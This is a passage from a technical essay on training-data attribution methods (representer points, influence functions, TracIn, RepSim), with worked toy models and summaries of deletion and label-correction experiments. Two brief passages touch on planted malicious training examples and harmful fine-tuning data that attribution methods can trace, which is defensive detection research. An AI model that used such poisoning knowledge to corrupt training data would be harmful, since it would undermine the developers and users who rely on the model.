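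Sui and colleagues allow for a *damping term*, a constant $\delta$ added to the diagonal of the Hessian so that its inverse exists. Damping reduces this error, but the user again has to choose a setting. If $\delta$ is much larger than the entries of the Hessian, the inverse is roughly $1/\delta$ times the identity matrix, and the specific terms become $-e_i\, f_i^{\top} f_t / (n\delta)$. These are ordinary representer values based on the labels, with $\delta$ in place of $2\lambda$, so the ranking would again be nearly the same for every car. The Hessian is small for confident networks, so even a modest $\delta$ could have this effect. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reports that the accuracy of influence functions often rises to a single peak and then falls as the same constant grows. The stability tests of RPS-LJE varied the learning rate but not the damping.

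## Does a representer value measure the effect of a training example?

RPS-LJE and influence functions disagree with representer points partly because they measure something different. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, while a representer value is the example's share of an existing logit. Yeh and colleagues wrote that they wanted to know how far a training example affects a test prediction, which sounds like a question about removal, but Theorem 3.1 only divides the logit among the training examples. The two measures can differ even in a model with three training examples.

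### Removing the examples one at a time

The earlier linear model had training features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with targets 1, −1 and 1. Its layer was $(0.75, -0.25)$, and it predicted 1.25 for the test input $(2,1)$. To find a leave-one-out effect, we delete one example's loss from the objective, keep the penalty and the other two losses, and solve for the layer again. Without $(1,0)$, for instance, the equations become $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 3b = 0$, so the layer is $(0.6, -0.2)$ and the prediction falls to 1.0.

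| Example removed | New layer | New prediction | Fall in prediction | Influence estimate | Representer value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.4 | −0.15 | −0.094 | −0.75 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The signs agree, and $(1,1)$ comes first on every measure. But $(0,1)$ has the second-largest representer value in absolute terms and the smallest leave-one-out effect.

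The effects are smaller than the representer values because refitting changes the errors on the other two examples, and therefore their weights. Removing $(0,1)$ and refitting raises the representer value of $(1,0)$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of $(1,1)$ from 1.5 to 0.6, so the new prediction is 1.4. Without refitting, removing the −0.75 contributed by $(0,1)$ would raise the prediction to 2.0.

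The result also depends on what "removing" an example means. Deleting a row of data and rerunning the same code averages the loss over two examples but leaves $\lambda$ at $1/6$, which weakens the penalty relative to each remaining loss. The falls in the prediction are then −0.008, −0.298 and 0.65. Removing $(1,0)$ now raises the prediction very slightly, and the order by size is the same as for the representer values. The problem remains with a larger training set, because the change in the penalty and the effect of a single example shrink at about the same rate. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) therefore describes each attribution method by the behaviour it measures, the change it makes to the data, and the training that follows.

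### What the inverse Hessian adds

The influence estimates in the table give the same ranking as the leave-one-out effects. Tsai and colleagues write an influence function as a weight times a similarity, just like a representer value, which makes the two easy to compare. For a linear layer with one output and an L2 penalty, the estimated fall in the test logit is

$$2\lambda\,\alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} H^{-1} f_t$$

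where $\alpha_i$ is the ordinary importance weight and $H$ is the Hessian of the penalised objective. The representer value is $\alpha_i f_i^{\top} f_t$, so the only difference is the matrix $2\lambda H^{-1}$ between the two feature vectors.

With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian has two parts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j f_j^{\top} + 2\lambda I$$

The first part comes from the training examples and the second from the penalty. If the penalty were strong enough to make the first part negligible, $2\lambda H^{-1}$ would be close to the identity matrix and the two measures would agree. A representer value is therefore the influence an example would have if only the penalty limited how far the layer's weights move. In a real model the other training examples limit this too, and Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as their "resistance" to the removal of an example.

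In the three-example model, the training features extend further along the diagonal $(1,1)$ than across it, so the matrix $2\lambda H^{-1}$ divides the part of a similarity along the diagonal by 4 and the part across it by 2. The similarity of $(0,1)$ to the test input is 1, made up of 1.5 along the diagonal and −0.5 across it. It shrinks to $0.375 - 0.25 = 0.125$. For $(1,0)$ both parts are positive, and the similarity shrinks only from 2 to 0.625. The two examples change places because the similarity of $(0,1)$ shrinks by a larger factor.

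The influence estimates are still too small because they treat removing an example as an infinitesimal change, and removing one of three examples is a large change. For squared error, dividing each estimate by one minus the example's *leverage* corrects this exactly. Leverage measures how strongly an example pulls its own prediction towards its target. The leverages here are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.5, and the corrected estimates equal the falls in the table. With thousands of examples and few features, most leverages are close to zero, so the correction is usually small.

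Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a linear classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They retrained the classifier without each of the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, leaving out one at a time. The predicted changes in the loss closely matched the actual changes.

They also tried leaving out the inverse Hessian, with a classifier that told ones from sevens. The remaining expression ranks the training images in the same order as representer values based on the labels, or in exactly the reverse order. Pixel values are never negative, so for a test image of a seven, every training image of a seven came out as helpful and every training image of a one as harmful. With the full influence function, many of the harmful images were sevens. Under the model, one of these sevens was so unlike the test image that training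 on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a seven. An inner product of non-negative features can't detect such a case.

### Examples that can replace each other

A training example's representer value differs most from its leave-one-out effect when the training set contains near-duplicates of it. Suppose a model with one feature has nine identical training examples, each with a feature of 1 and a target of 1, and let $2\lambda n$ equal 1 as before. The fitted layer is 0.9. For a test input with a feature of 1, each example has a representer value of 0.1, and the nine values add up to the prediction. Removing one example, with the penalty held fixed, lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.889, because the other eight representer values each rise to 0.111. The leave-one-out effect is 0.011, a ninth of the original representer value.

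Both numbers are correct. The nine leave-one-out effects sum to 0.1, but removing all nine examples together would lower the prediction by 0.9. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Representer values add up to the correct total in this model because a penalised layer trained on no data has zero weights, so removing the whole training set reduces the logit to zero.

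Representer values don't always add up to the effect of removing a group of examples smaller than the full training set. Removing both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from the three-example model lowers the prediction by 1.75, but their representer values add up to 2.0 and their leave-one-out effects add up to 1.0.

Redundancy also makes a list of top examples less useful, because ten nearly identical photographs can fill the top ten places without giving the viewer more information than one of them would. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) points out that methods that score examples separately and pick the highest ignore interactions and over-count near-duplicates. This criticism concerns influence functions, but representer points are chosen the same way.

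### The effect of one more training step

There is one change to the training for which a representer value does give the effect. Suppose that someone takes the fitted layer and carries out one more step of gradient descent on the loss of example $i$ alone, with step size $\eta$. The layer changes by $2\lambda n\,\eta\,\alpha_i f_i$, so the test logit changes by

$$2\lambda n\,\eta\;\alpha_i f_i^{\top} f_t$$

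which is the representer value times a constant. In the three-example model, a step of size 0.1 changes the test prediction by 0.05, −0.075 or 0.15, depending on the example. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* gives similar one-step readings of feature similarity and gradient similarity, and contrasts them with leave-one-out, which involves retraining.

If the example's loss is given slightly more weight and training continues, the layer's weights first move in the direction of $\alpha_i f_i$. A representer value measures this initial movement. The penalty and the other examples then push back until the weights settle at the point that the inverse Hessian predicts, and an influence function measures the total displacement. For a refitted layer, the extra step would be on the imitation loss, so it would only bring the refitted layer's output for that example closer to the original output.

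### Other ways to divide the same logit

A leave-one-out effect has a single value once the training procedure and the meaning of removal are fixed. The division of a logit doesn't. In the three-example model, the features of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ add up to those of $(1,1)$. Adding 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 to the three importance weights therefore changes nothing in the layer:

$$0.25\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(0,1) - 0.25\,(1,1) = (0,0)$$

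The weights become 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25, and the prediction for every possible input stays the same. But the shares of the prediction of 1.25 are now 1.0, −0.5 and 0.75, so the top example is $(1,0)$ rather than $(1,1)$. Adding four times as much instead gives shares of 2.5, 0.25 and −1.5. The last two shares have changed sign, and $(1,1)$ is now inhibitory.

This is the freedom that Tsai and colleagues proved, with $K$ as the table of similarities between training examples. Their Proposition 8 concerns a model that minimises an average loss plus an L2 penalty and is written as a weighted sum of similarities. In the notation used here, the possible weights are

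$$\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i} + v_i, \qquad Kv = 0$$

For the proof, substitute the weighted sum into the objective and set the gradient with respect to the weights to zero. Every term of the gradient contains $K$, which gives

$$K\left(\frac{1}{n}L' + 2\lambda\alpha\right) = 0$$

where $L'$ lists the derivatives of the losses. If $K$ has an inverse, the expression in brackets must be zero and the weights are unique. If it doesn't, the expression can be any vector that $K$ turns into zero. Proposition 9 states that such a vector changes no prediction, because $v^{\top}Kv$ is the squared length of $\sum_i v_i f_i$. If it is zero, the sum is the zero vector, and its inner product with any test input is zero too. $K$ has no inverse whenever there are more training examples than features.

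The propositions don't single out one set of weights, so choosing $v = 0$ needs a separate argument. Tsai and colleagues cite the sensitivity of the loss, but there are other reasons. With this choice, each weight depends only on the example's own error once the layer is known, so two copies of a photograph with the same label get the same weight. Other choices could give weight to one copy and none to the other. These are also the only weights that can be read as the effect of a training step. An extra step on $(1,1)$ changes the test prediction in proportion to 1.5, regardless of which weights are chosen.

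These are good reasons, but they depend on how the model was trained. The sum alone can't justify saying that one example matters more than another, because other weights would give the same total but rank the examples differently. If we instead chose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, the shares would be about 1.17, −0.42 and 0.5, and $(1,0)$ would rank first.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is another division, based on removing examples. It averages the change from adding an example over all subsets of the other examples, with every subset size counting equally. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe its use for training data, usually with the loss as the quantity to divide. If we apply it to the prediction in the three-example model, again with the penalty held fixed, the shares are 0.65, −0.30 and 0.90. They add up to 1.25, as the representer values do, but they rank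 the examples in the same order as the leave-one-out effects. The computation is prohibitive because $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets. Three examples need eight fits, and thirty would need about a billion.

### Removing an example from a neural network

The examples so far have fixed features, but retraining a neural network without a photograph would also change the feature vectors of the test input and all the other photographs. A representer value uses features from a network trained on the photograph. The photograph may have shaped the earlier layers and still have almost no importance weight, because the network now fits it well. No correction to the final layer can recover the photograph's effect on those earlier layers.

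Refitting widens the gap between an example's representer value and the effect of removing it. In an earlier example, the original layer was 1, the two training examples had features 1 and 2, and the refitted layer at $\lambda = 0.001$ was 0.994. For a test input with a feature of 1, the second example has a representer value of 0.68, about two thirds of the logit. Yet if we leave it out of the refit and hold the penalty fixed, the layer only falls to 0.980. The logit drops by 0.013, about a fiftieth of the representer value. The first example is enough to reproduce the original layer almost exactly, because its target came from that layer. We can also learn little about the original network from this removal, because that network learned from both examples and would have given different targets without one of them.

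Measuring the real effect of a training example requires retraining the whole network repeatedly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the error of a leave-one-out estimate takes about four times as many trainings. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 training sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 used to train GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and the order of the data, so less of the difference between them was due to chance.

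Influence functions don't reliably give the leave-one-out effect in deep networks either. Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise work by Bae and colleagues, who identified several sources of error. For example, the estimate resembles further training from the final parameters more than training from scratch, and the damping term and unfinished optimisation add more error. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions come closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions near their old values. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it.

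By that standard, a representer value is the exact value of a training example's contribution to a prediction, not a poor approximation of its leave-one-out effect. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* states that an example's contribution need not equal its influence on how well the probe fits, which is why the study also retrained the probe without each gorilla in turn. Deletion experiments on networks, which remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, test whether representer values are useful for a purpose that the theorem doesn't cover.

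### Why influence functions returned zeros

Yeh and colleagues listed numerical stability as an advantage of their method. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they found influences of zero for over 30 per cent. For roughly 200 more, the largest absolute influence was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$. The largest representer values, however, were well away from zero for every picture.

Koh and Liang's formula for two classes shows how a confident prediction produces these zeros. The influence on the test loss is the influence on the test logit multiplied by $-(1 - p)$ (with the sign reversed for the other class), where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. If the correct class leads by 20, $1 - p$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Many programs store numbers in 32 bits, which can't represent a $p$ that close to 1, so they round it to 1 once the lead exceeds about 17.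 This makes $1 - p$ zero, so the influence of every training example is also zero.

With two classes, this factor is the same for all training examples, so in exact arithmetic it scales their influences without changing the ranking. Leaving it out gives the influence on the logit, which is fairer to compare with a representer value. Tsai and colleagues define influence this way, using the model's output instead of the test loss. Tailor and colleagues note that one can compare outputs directly, for instance when the test input has no label.

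An influence of zero may also be close to the true change in loss when one training example is removed. If a network is almost certain that a picture shows a truck, it will probably be almost as certain when trained without one of the 50,000 training pictures, so the loss will hardly change. In this case, influence functions fail only at ranking the examples.

Switching to the logit can still fail if the training examples are also classified with near certainty. Their errors and the entries of the Hessian are then tiny, so the influence is a ratio of two very small numbers, which rounding can make inaccurate. This may apply to the toy dataset in the 2018 paper's appendix. Refitting with an L2 penalty helps representer points by keeping the errors and the Hessian away from zero, but influence functions computed on the same refitted layer would get the same benefit. Yeh and colleagues compared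 influence on the loss with shares of the logit, so the zeros are evidence against using the loss and against its implementation, but not evidence that a decomposition measures the effect of training data better.

### The case for decomposition

Representer values still describe how the fitted layer arrives at a given logit. Anyone with the features and the weights can check the values' total against the logit in seconds, whereas checking a leave-one-out effect requires training the network many times and gives an average over random seeds. Representer values also describe the network in use, while retraining always produces a different one.

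A decomposition is more informative than single removals when many examples together support a prediction. In the model with nine identical examples, someone who looked only at single removals might conclude that no example mattered much, although together they account for the whole prediction. The values also satisfy what Tsai and colleagues call the *efficiency axiom*, which requires the scores of all training examples to add up to the model's output. Leave-one-out effects don't generally do this. In the three-example model they add up to 0.85, but the prediction is 1.25.

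It matters that representer values add up if they are used to divide something. Tailor and colleagues mention paying the creators of training data as one use of attribution, and splitting a fixed sum requires shares with a fixed total. But the creators could reasonably object to a division that depends on a choice of weights, especially if another choice with identical predictions would pay them more.

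Representer values can help someone repairing a dataset find candidates for deletion, such as the four antelope photographs, but only retraining without them shows whether the deletion helps.

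## What is lost by looking only at the last layer?

A representer value counts two inputs as similar if the features entering the final linear layer point in the same direction. Those features determine the prediction, so they contain everything about the input that affects the logits. But training only pushes the earlier layers to keep information that separates the classes. A network that tells cars from horses can discard a car's colour, its unusual make and the street behind it, and a network that labels comments as toxic or harmless can discard their wording.

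Suppose a comment classifier has one unit for insults and one for threats, and the next layer adds them into one feature, "toxic". An insult has the values $(1, 0)$ in the earlier layer and a threat has $(0, 1)$, so their similarity there is 0. In the last layer, both have a "toxic" value of 1, so their similarity is 1. If the network flags an insult, a representer point explanation assigns as much influence to a training example with a threat as to an equally weighted one with an insult. This correctly describes the last layer, but it doesn't show which examples led the network to recognise insults.

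How much information about the input a network can drop depends partly on the number of classes. With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. With 1,000 classes, they depend on 999 such differences, so the features have to keep more of it.

### Splitting a score into loss and similarity

The most detailed criticism of last-layer methods comes from Chih-Kuan Yeh, the first author of the 2018 paper. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh and colleagues write the main attribution scores as a product of three factors:

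$$I(x_i, x_t) = L(x_i)\; S(x_i, x_t)\; L(x_t)$$

$S$ measures the similarity of the two inputs, and the two $L$ factors measure how steeply the loss on each input changes with the model's output. For representer points, $L(x_i)$ is the importance weight (up to its sign), $L(x_t)$ is 1, and $S$ is the feature similarity. If TracIn uses only last-layer gradients, its $S$ is also the feature similarity. Most of the paper's detailed measurements are of this version of TracIn, but a fault in the similarity affects representer points too.

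One dataset contained online comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". On average, 49 of the top 100 training comments by last-layer TracIn were also in the top 100 by the loss factor alone, but only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 random test comments. Two quite different test comments, a long reproach to a Wikipedia user and a fake notice from "Wikipedia Staff", had the same two training comments at the top, in reverse order. One of these training comments contains a crude insult but is labeled "non-toxic", so the model probably fits it badly.

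These are the repeated lists that Sui and colleagues found. Yeh and colleagues hypothesize that last-layer features are "too reductive" to measure how similar two sentences are.

### The cancellation effect

Their main explanation is different. Training examples can push a weight in opposite directions, so that the pushes nearly cancel and the weight hardly moves. Each example still gets a large score through that weight. Yeh and colleagues call this the *cancellation effect* and measure it for a group of weights $W$ by comparing the sum of the pushes with the actual movement:

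$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \partial L_i / \partial W_c \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

Here $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the step size. If 51 examples push a bias up by 0.1 each and 49 push it down by 0.1 each, the sizes of the pushes total 10 and the bias moves by 0.2, so the ratio is 50.

Biases are an extreme case because nearly every example changes them. In a small convolutional network that sorted AG News stories into four topics, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. (The totals printed in the paper imply ratios about 50 times larger for both, so the comparison still holds.) Only 102 of the network's roughly 21,000 parameters, not counting word embeddings, were biases, but leaving them out of TracIn improved its results.

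Those results come from a deletion test. The researchers removed the training examples that a method rated most helpful for a test input, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its output for the correct class. They did the same for the examples rated most harmful. If the method is good, removing the helpful examples should lower the output a lot, giving a large negative number, and removing the harmful ones should give a large positive number. The table shows the results for TracIn computed from one layer at a time.

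| Layer | Average cosine between gradients of different inputs | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

The early layers clearly did better. But cancellation and the cosine between gradients both rise towards the end of the network, so the table can't show which of them makes the later layers do worse. This measure of cancellation also doesn't apply to representer points, because their final layer is at a stationary point, where the weights have stopped moving and the cancellation ratio has no finite value. Representer values can cancel in another way, when large positive and negative values add up to a small logit, but the ratio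 doesn't measure that.

### Gradients of the word embeddings

The first layer of a language classifier is usually a table with one vector, the *word embedding*, for each word or part of a word. Yeh and colleagues propose applying TracIn to this table and call the result *TracIn-WE*. A sentence has a nonzero gradient only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words $w$ that both inputs share. Leaving out the step size and the sum over checkpoints, it is

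$$\sum_{w \,\in\, x_i \cap x_t} \left(\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta_w}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_w}$$

where $\theta_w$ is the embedding of $w$.

This does more than count shared words, because the gradient for a word passes back through every layer above it and so depends on the context. The paper's example uses a model for MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the word "not", the gradients of "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read" had an inner product of 0.34. With a sentence in which "not" was part of "not only", the inner product was −0.05. Sentences with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because every input has the same start and end markers.

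The sum also shows which words matter. One training comment contained both "lazy" and "end". For a test comment that called someone too lazy, "lazy" contributed −7.6 of a total of −9.2. For another test comment, which advised ending one's life, "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45.

### The deletion tests

The main tests used BERT models on three datasets: toxic comments and AG News, with 50,000 training examples each, and MNLI, with about 433,000 sentence pairs. For the two smaller datasets, the researchers removed between 10 and 100 examples per test input and retrained ten times for each number removed. By their count, the tests on these two datasets took 48,000 training runs. Each cell below gives two average changes, the first after removing helpful examples and the second after removing harmful ones.

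| Data and model | Representer points | Last-layer TracIn | Word overlap | TracIn-WE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, BERT | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.100 / 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.016 / 0.028 | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.166 / 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | not tested | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.198 / 0.169 (ten words per input) |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | −0.004 / 0.012 | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | −0.030 / 0.033 |

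The "word overlap" column is a control that keeps the loss factors of last-layer TracIn but replaces the feature similarity with TF-IDF, a simple measure that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. On the first two rows, TF-IDF easily beat the trained network's features, which is good evidence that the features had lost useful information. Word overlap didn't help on MNLI, where a single negation can change the right answer.

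The RoBERTa result is weaker than the paper suggests, because the standard deviations (0.027 and 0.019 for representer points, 0.015 and 0.019 for TracIn-WE) were about as large as the differences between the two methods.

In a smaller experiment, 50 harmful training examples were removed for each of 40 misclassified comments to see whether retraining would correct the mistake. It did so 73 per cent of the time when TracIn-WE chose the examples and 33 per cent of the time when last-layer influence functions chose them. Retraining without removing anything corrected the mistake 30 per cent of the time, so removing the last-layer choices made almost no difference.

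These tests show that representer points are a poor guide to which examples to delete, but the decomposition of the logit is still correct. Yeh and colleagues also limit their analysis of cancellation to networks that have all their layers trained and output a single classification. They write that the analysis may not hold if only the last layer is fine-tuned or if the model generates text.

### Is the first layer really better?

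Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the claim on four language models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to eight standard language tasks and scored the training examples separately using different groups of layers. They then removed the 30 per cent of examples with the lowest scores and retrained. They repeated each configuration ten times.

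The word embeddings had the least cancellation, but across the models, a layer's cancellation correlated only weakly with accuracy after removal (between −0.3 and 0.3 with ordinary averaging). Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a weight with extreme cancellation can make it easier to separate a mislabelled example from a clean one. In the larger models, the early and middle attention layers often gave the best results. The final classification layer was usually worst, and on Mistral the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15 per cent.

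The last layer performed poorly partly because of how the scores were combined. Averaging over many validation examples lets a few huge scores dominate. Voting instead gives $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest score for each validation example, $k-1$ to the next lowest, and so on. With voting, last-layer TracIn rose from 12th place to joint first on Mistral and from 10th to second on RoBERTa, so the last layer did contain information about which labels were wrong.

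However, voting can't improve an explanation of a single prediction, because with only one input the votes rank the training examples in the same order as the scores. The study also didn't include representer points, and on Llama no method beat removing examples at random. Its results cast doubt on whether cancellation is the cause and whether using the first layer is the remedy, but not on the finding that the last layer is a weak basis for choosing which examples to remove.

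### When the last layer is enough

Hammoudeh and Lowd reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They object that final layers are seldom at a stationary point and that influence may be visible only in other layers. In their own experiments with the same architecture and dataset, some attacks that planted malicious training examples showed up clearly in the final layer, while others showed up only in the first. They therefore consider representer points suitable only for behaviour that is obvious in the final layer. They add that the extra fitting makes comparisons awkward, because other methods may be explaining a model with different parameters.

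Looking only at the last layer is attractive because it takes less computation. Timings that Yeh and colleagues report for their convolutional network imply that scoring 50,000 training examples for one test input takes about 0.4 seconds with last-layer TracIn and 20 seconds with TracIn-WE. Representer points also need only the finished model, whereas TracIn works best with checkpoints that many developers never saved or published. Using gradients from the whole network as features, which leads to the *neural tangent kernel*, brings the earlier layers back in but takes more computation. Tsai and colleagues have compared such choices.

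For image classifiers, the last layer often seems adequate, but the evidence is thin and consists mostly of plausible examples. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Yeh and colleagues found that representer values and influence functions agreed on which classes helped and which harmed. But the two methods would also be expected to agree about classes if the last layer's features kept little other information. The case for using only the last layer is stronger when it is the only part trained on the data in question, as with the probe for the sex of gorillas. No earlier layer has learned from those labels, so looking only at the last layer misses none of their influence.

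### Language models that generate text

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, at every position in a text. For the final layer, each position in the training text is therefore a training example, and each token in the vocabulary is a class. If the layer trains on the text itself with an L2 penalty, each position has the usual softmax weights, positive for the token that came next and negative for every other token.

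But the sums become enormous. If a model is trained on a trillion tokens and each token's features are 4,096 two-byte numbers, the features alone take up about 8 petabytes. A 200-token reply also has 200 predictions to explain, so someone who wants a single list of influential documents has to decide how to combine the 200 explanations.

A language model has tens of thousands of classes, so its features can't be as reductive as a toxicity classifier's, but they are specialised for predicting the next token. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and its training data include the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." The only position in that sentence followed by "Paris" is the start, before any mention of France, so its features probably have little in common with those of the prompt. All the other positions have negative weights for "Paris". The sentence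 may therefore get hardly any credit, or count as inhibitory, even if the earlier layers learned the fact from it.

Recent studies of language models mostly compare the features directly, without the importance weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, call this *RepSim*. It ranks training examples by the similarity of their *hidden states*, the vectors a model computes at each position. These similarities don't add up to a logit, so RepSim isn't representer point selection.

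Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b and compared RepSim with three gradient-based methods. In one test, 20 harmful examples made up 8 per cent of the fine-tuning data. When the fine-tuned Llama2 gave a harmful answer, RepSim ranked a harmful training example first 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for the best gradient-based method. In matching sentences that expressed the same emotion, RepSim scored 88.5 per cent and the best gradient-based method scored 33.2 per cent. For simple arithmetic problems, all the methods scored 98 per cent or more.

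These results show that hidden states keep the category of a text, but not that RepSim finds the examples that caused an answer. The test counted any example from the right category as influential, which favours a measure of similarity. RepSim was also less thorough than its accuracy suggests. For Mistral, its top 20 places contained only about 16 per cent of the harmful examples. More persuasive evidence comes from a further experiment on emotions and grammar exercises, in which models fine-tuned only on RepSim's selections did better than models fine-tuned on the other methods' selections. Importance weights would reorder all these lists in favour of badly fitted examples, so RepSim's success can't be credited to representer points.

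*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) interprets such a ranking more cautiously. It retrieves training data by similarity in the model's representation and explicitly makes no claim about influence, which would require estimating the results of retraining.

Methods based on hidden states and methods based on gradients also select different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets, with 1,000 training documents for each. It tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type, and it never exceeded 65 per cent between hidden-state and gradient-based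 methods.

The study doesn't determine which type is right, and both produce some odd-looking examples. With raw gradients and with final-layer hidden states, refusals of unsafe requests sometimes appeared next to statements of the date at which a model's knowledge ends. These responses have no topic in common, but neither solves the task in the prompt. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports a similar problem with gradients, whose similarity depended mainly on the format of an answer rather than the content of the task, across model sizes and stages of training. Using gradients to include the earlier layers therefore doesn't guarantee a similarity that a person would accept.

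## How do representer values perform in tests against other methods?

The theorem guarantees that representer values add up to the logit at a stationary point, so researchers have instead tested whether the values are useful. They have checked whether the values help find wrong labels, whether deleting the top-ranked examples changes a prediction, and whether those examples look like sensible reasons for it. Most of these tests used small networks and date from 2018 to 2024. The scores depend heavily on which importance weights the researchers computed.

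### Finding wrong labels

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 pictures of automobiles and horses and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. A logistic regression trained on this data classified only 55 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A simulated user then checked part of the training set and corrected every wrong label in it, and the researchers retrained the model.

The test compared three ways to order pictures when checking them for wrong labels: by the size of each picture's importance weight for its own label, by influence functions, and at random. Averaged over five random splits, the importance weights uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions and led to a more accurate corrected model. Both methods did better than checking at random.

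This test uses only the weights, not feature similarity, because the user never asks about a particular test input. The researchers had trained the model on the labels with an L2 penalty, so if it gives an example's label a probability of $p$, the example's weight for that label is $1 - p$ divided by a constant. The loss on the same example is $-\log p$. Both grow as $p$ falls, so sorting by weight gives the same order as sorting by training loss. The 2018 result shows that training loss, which can be computed without a representer theorem, is good at finding wrong labels. The paper mentions four ways of ordering the pictures but describes only three, and training loss isn't one of those three.

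Sui and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 on their pictures of cars and horses, film reviews and credit data, with 20 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They ranked each example by its representer value *for itself*, which is its weight times the squared length of its own features. They report that, for the original method, ranking by loss instead made no difference.

After the user had checked 40 per cent of the pictures, RPS-LJE, a variant without a penalty, had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original method. The paper that introduced RPS-LJE describes this as a 3 per cent improvement, which implies about 2,000 wrong labels in total. For the film reviews, RPS-LJE led by about 35 labels, or 1 per cent. The paper leaves the original method out of the credit test on the grounds that refitting with a penalty is incompatible with that test's decision trees.

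Such small gaps are to be expected, because all the methods use the example's own error. For a model with two classes and one logit, let $e = 1 - p$ be the error on an example's own label. Leaving out constants, the rankings use the following quantities:

| Ranking | Part from the error | Part from the features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | $-\log(1 - e)$ | none |
| Importance weight | $e$ | none |
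| Representer value for itself | $e$ | $f_i^{\top} f_i$ |
| Influence on itself | $e^2$ | $f_i^{\top} H^{-1} f_i$ |

RPS-LJE also combines the error with the inverse Hessian. If the features vary less than the errors, all these methods will give the user mostly the same examples. Sui and colleagues didn't include the training loss as a baseline, so their test can't show whether the feature part helps. They also left out TracIn because it needs checkpoints from training.

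The equivalence with the loss holds only for weights based on labels. If the layer was refitted to imitate the original network, a correctly labelled picture and a mislabelled one with identical features get the same weights and so rank equally. The original method clearly beat random checking in the 2021 test, which suggests that its weights were based on labels. But a network that had partly learned the wrong labels would make less confident predictions for those pictures, which could also have raised their weights.

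### Deleting examples and retraining

Tsai and colleagues tested whether each method finds training examples that lower the network's score for a test input. For each input, they removed the examples that the method scored most negative, retrained the network, and measured how much the network's score for that input rose. They removed up to 10 per cent of the training set, in steps of 2 per cent, and averaged the rise over the steps. A higher average means the method was better at finding these examples.

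The experiment was practical only because the networks were small. Each had three layers and separated two classes, with 5,000 to 6,000 training examples per class. The pairs of classes were the digits 1 and 5 from MNIST, airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, toxic and non-toxic comments, and world and sports news. The image networks had about 95,000 parameters and the text networks 1.6 million, mostly word embeddings. The researchers trained 50 networks for each image task and 200 for each text task, and explained ten test inputs per network. For the image tasks, they report 11,000 retrainings, which took about four days.

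| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
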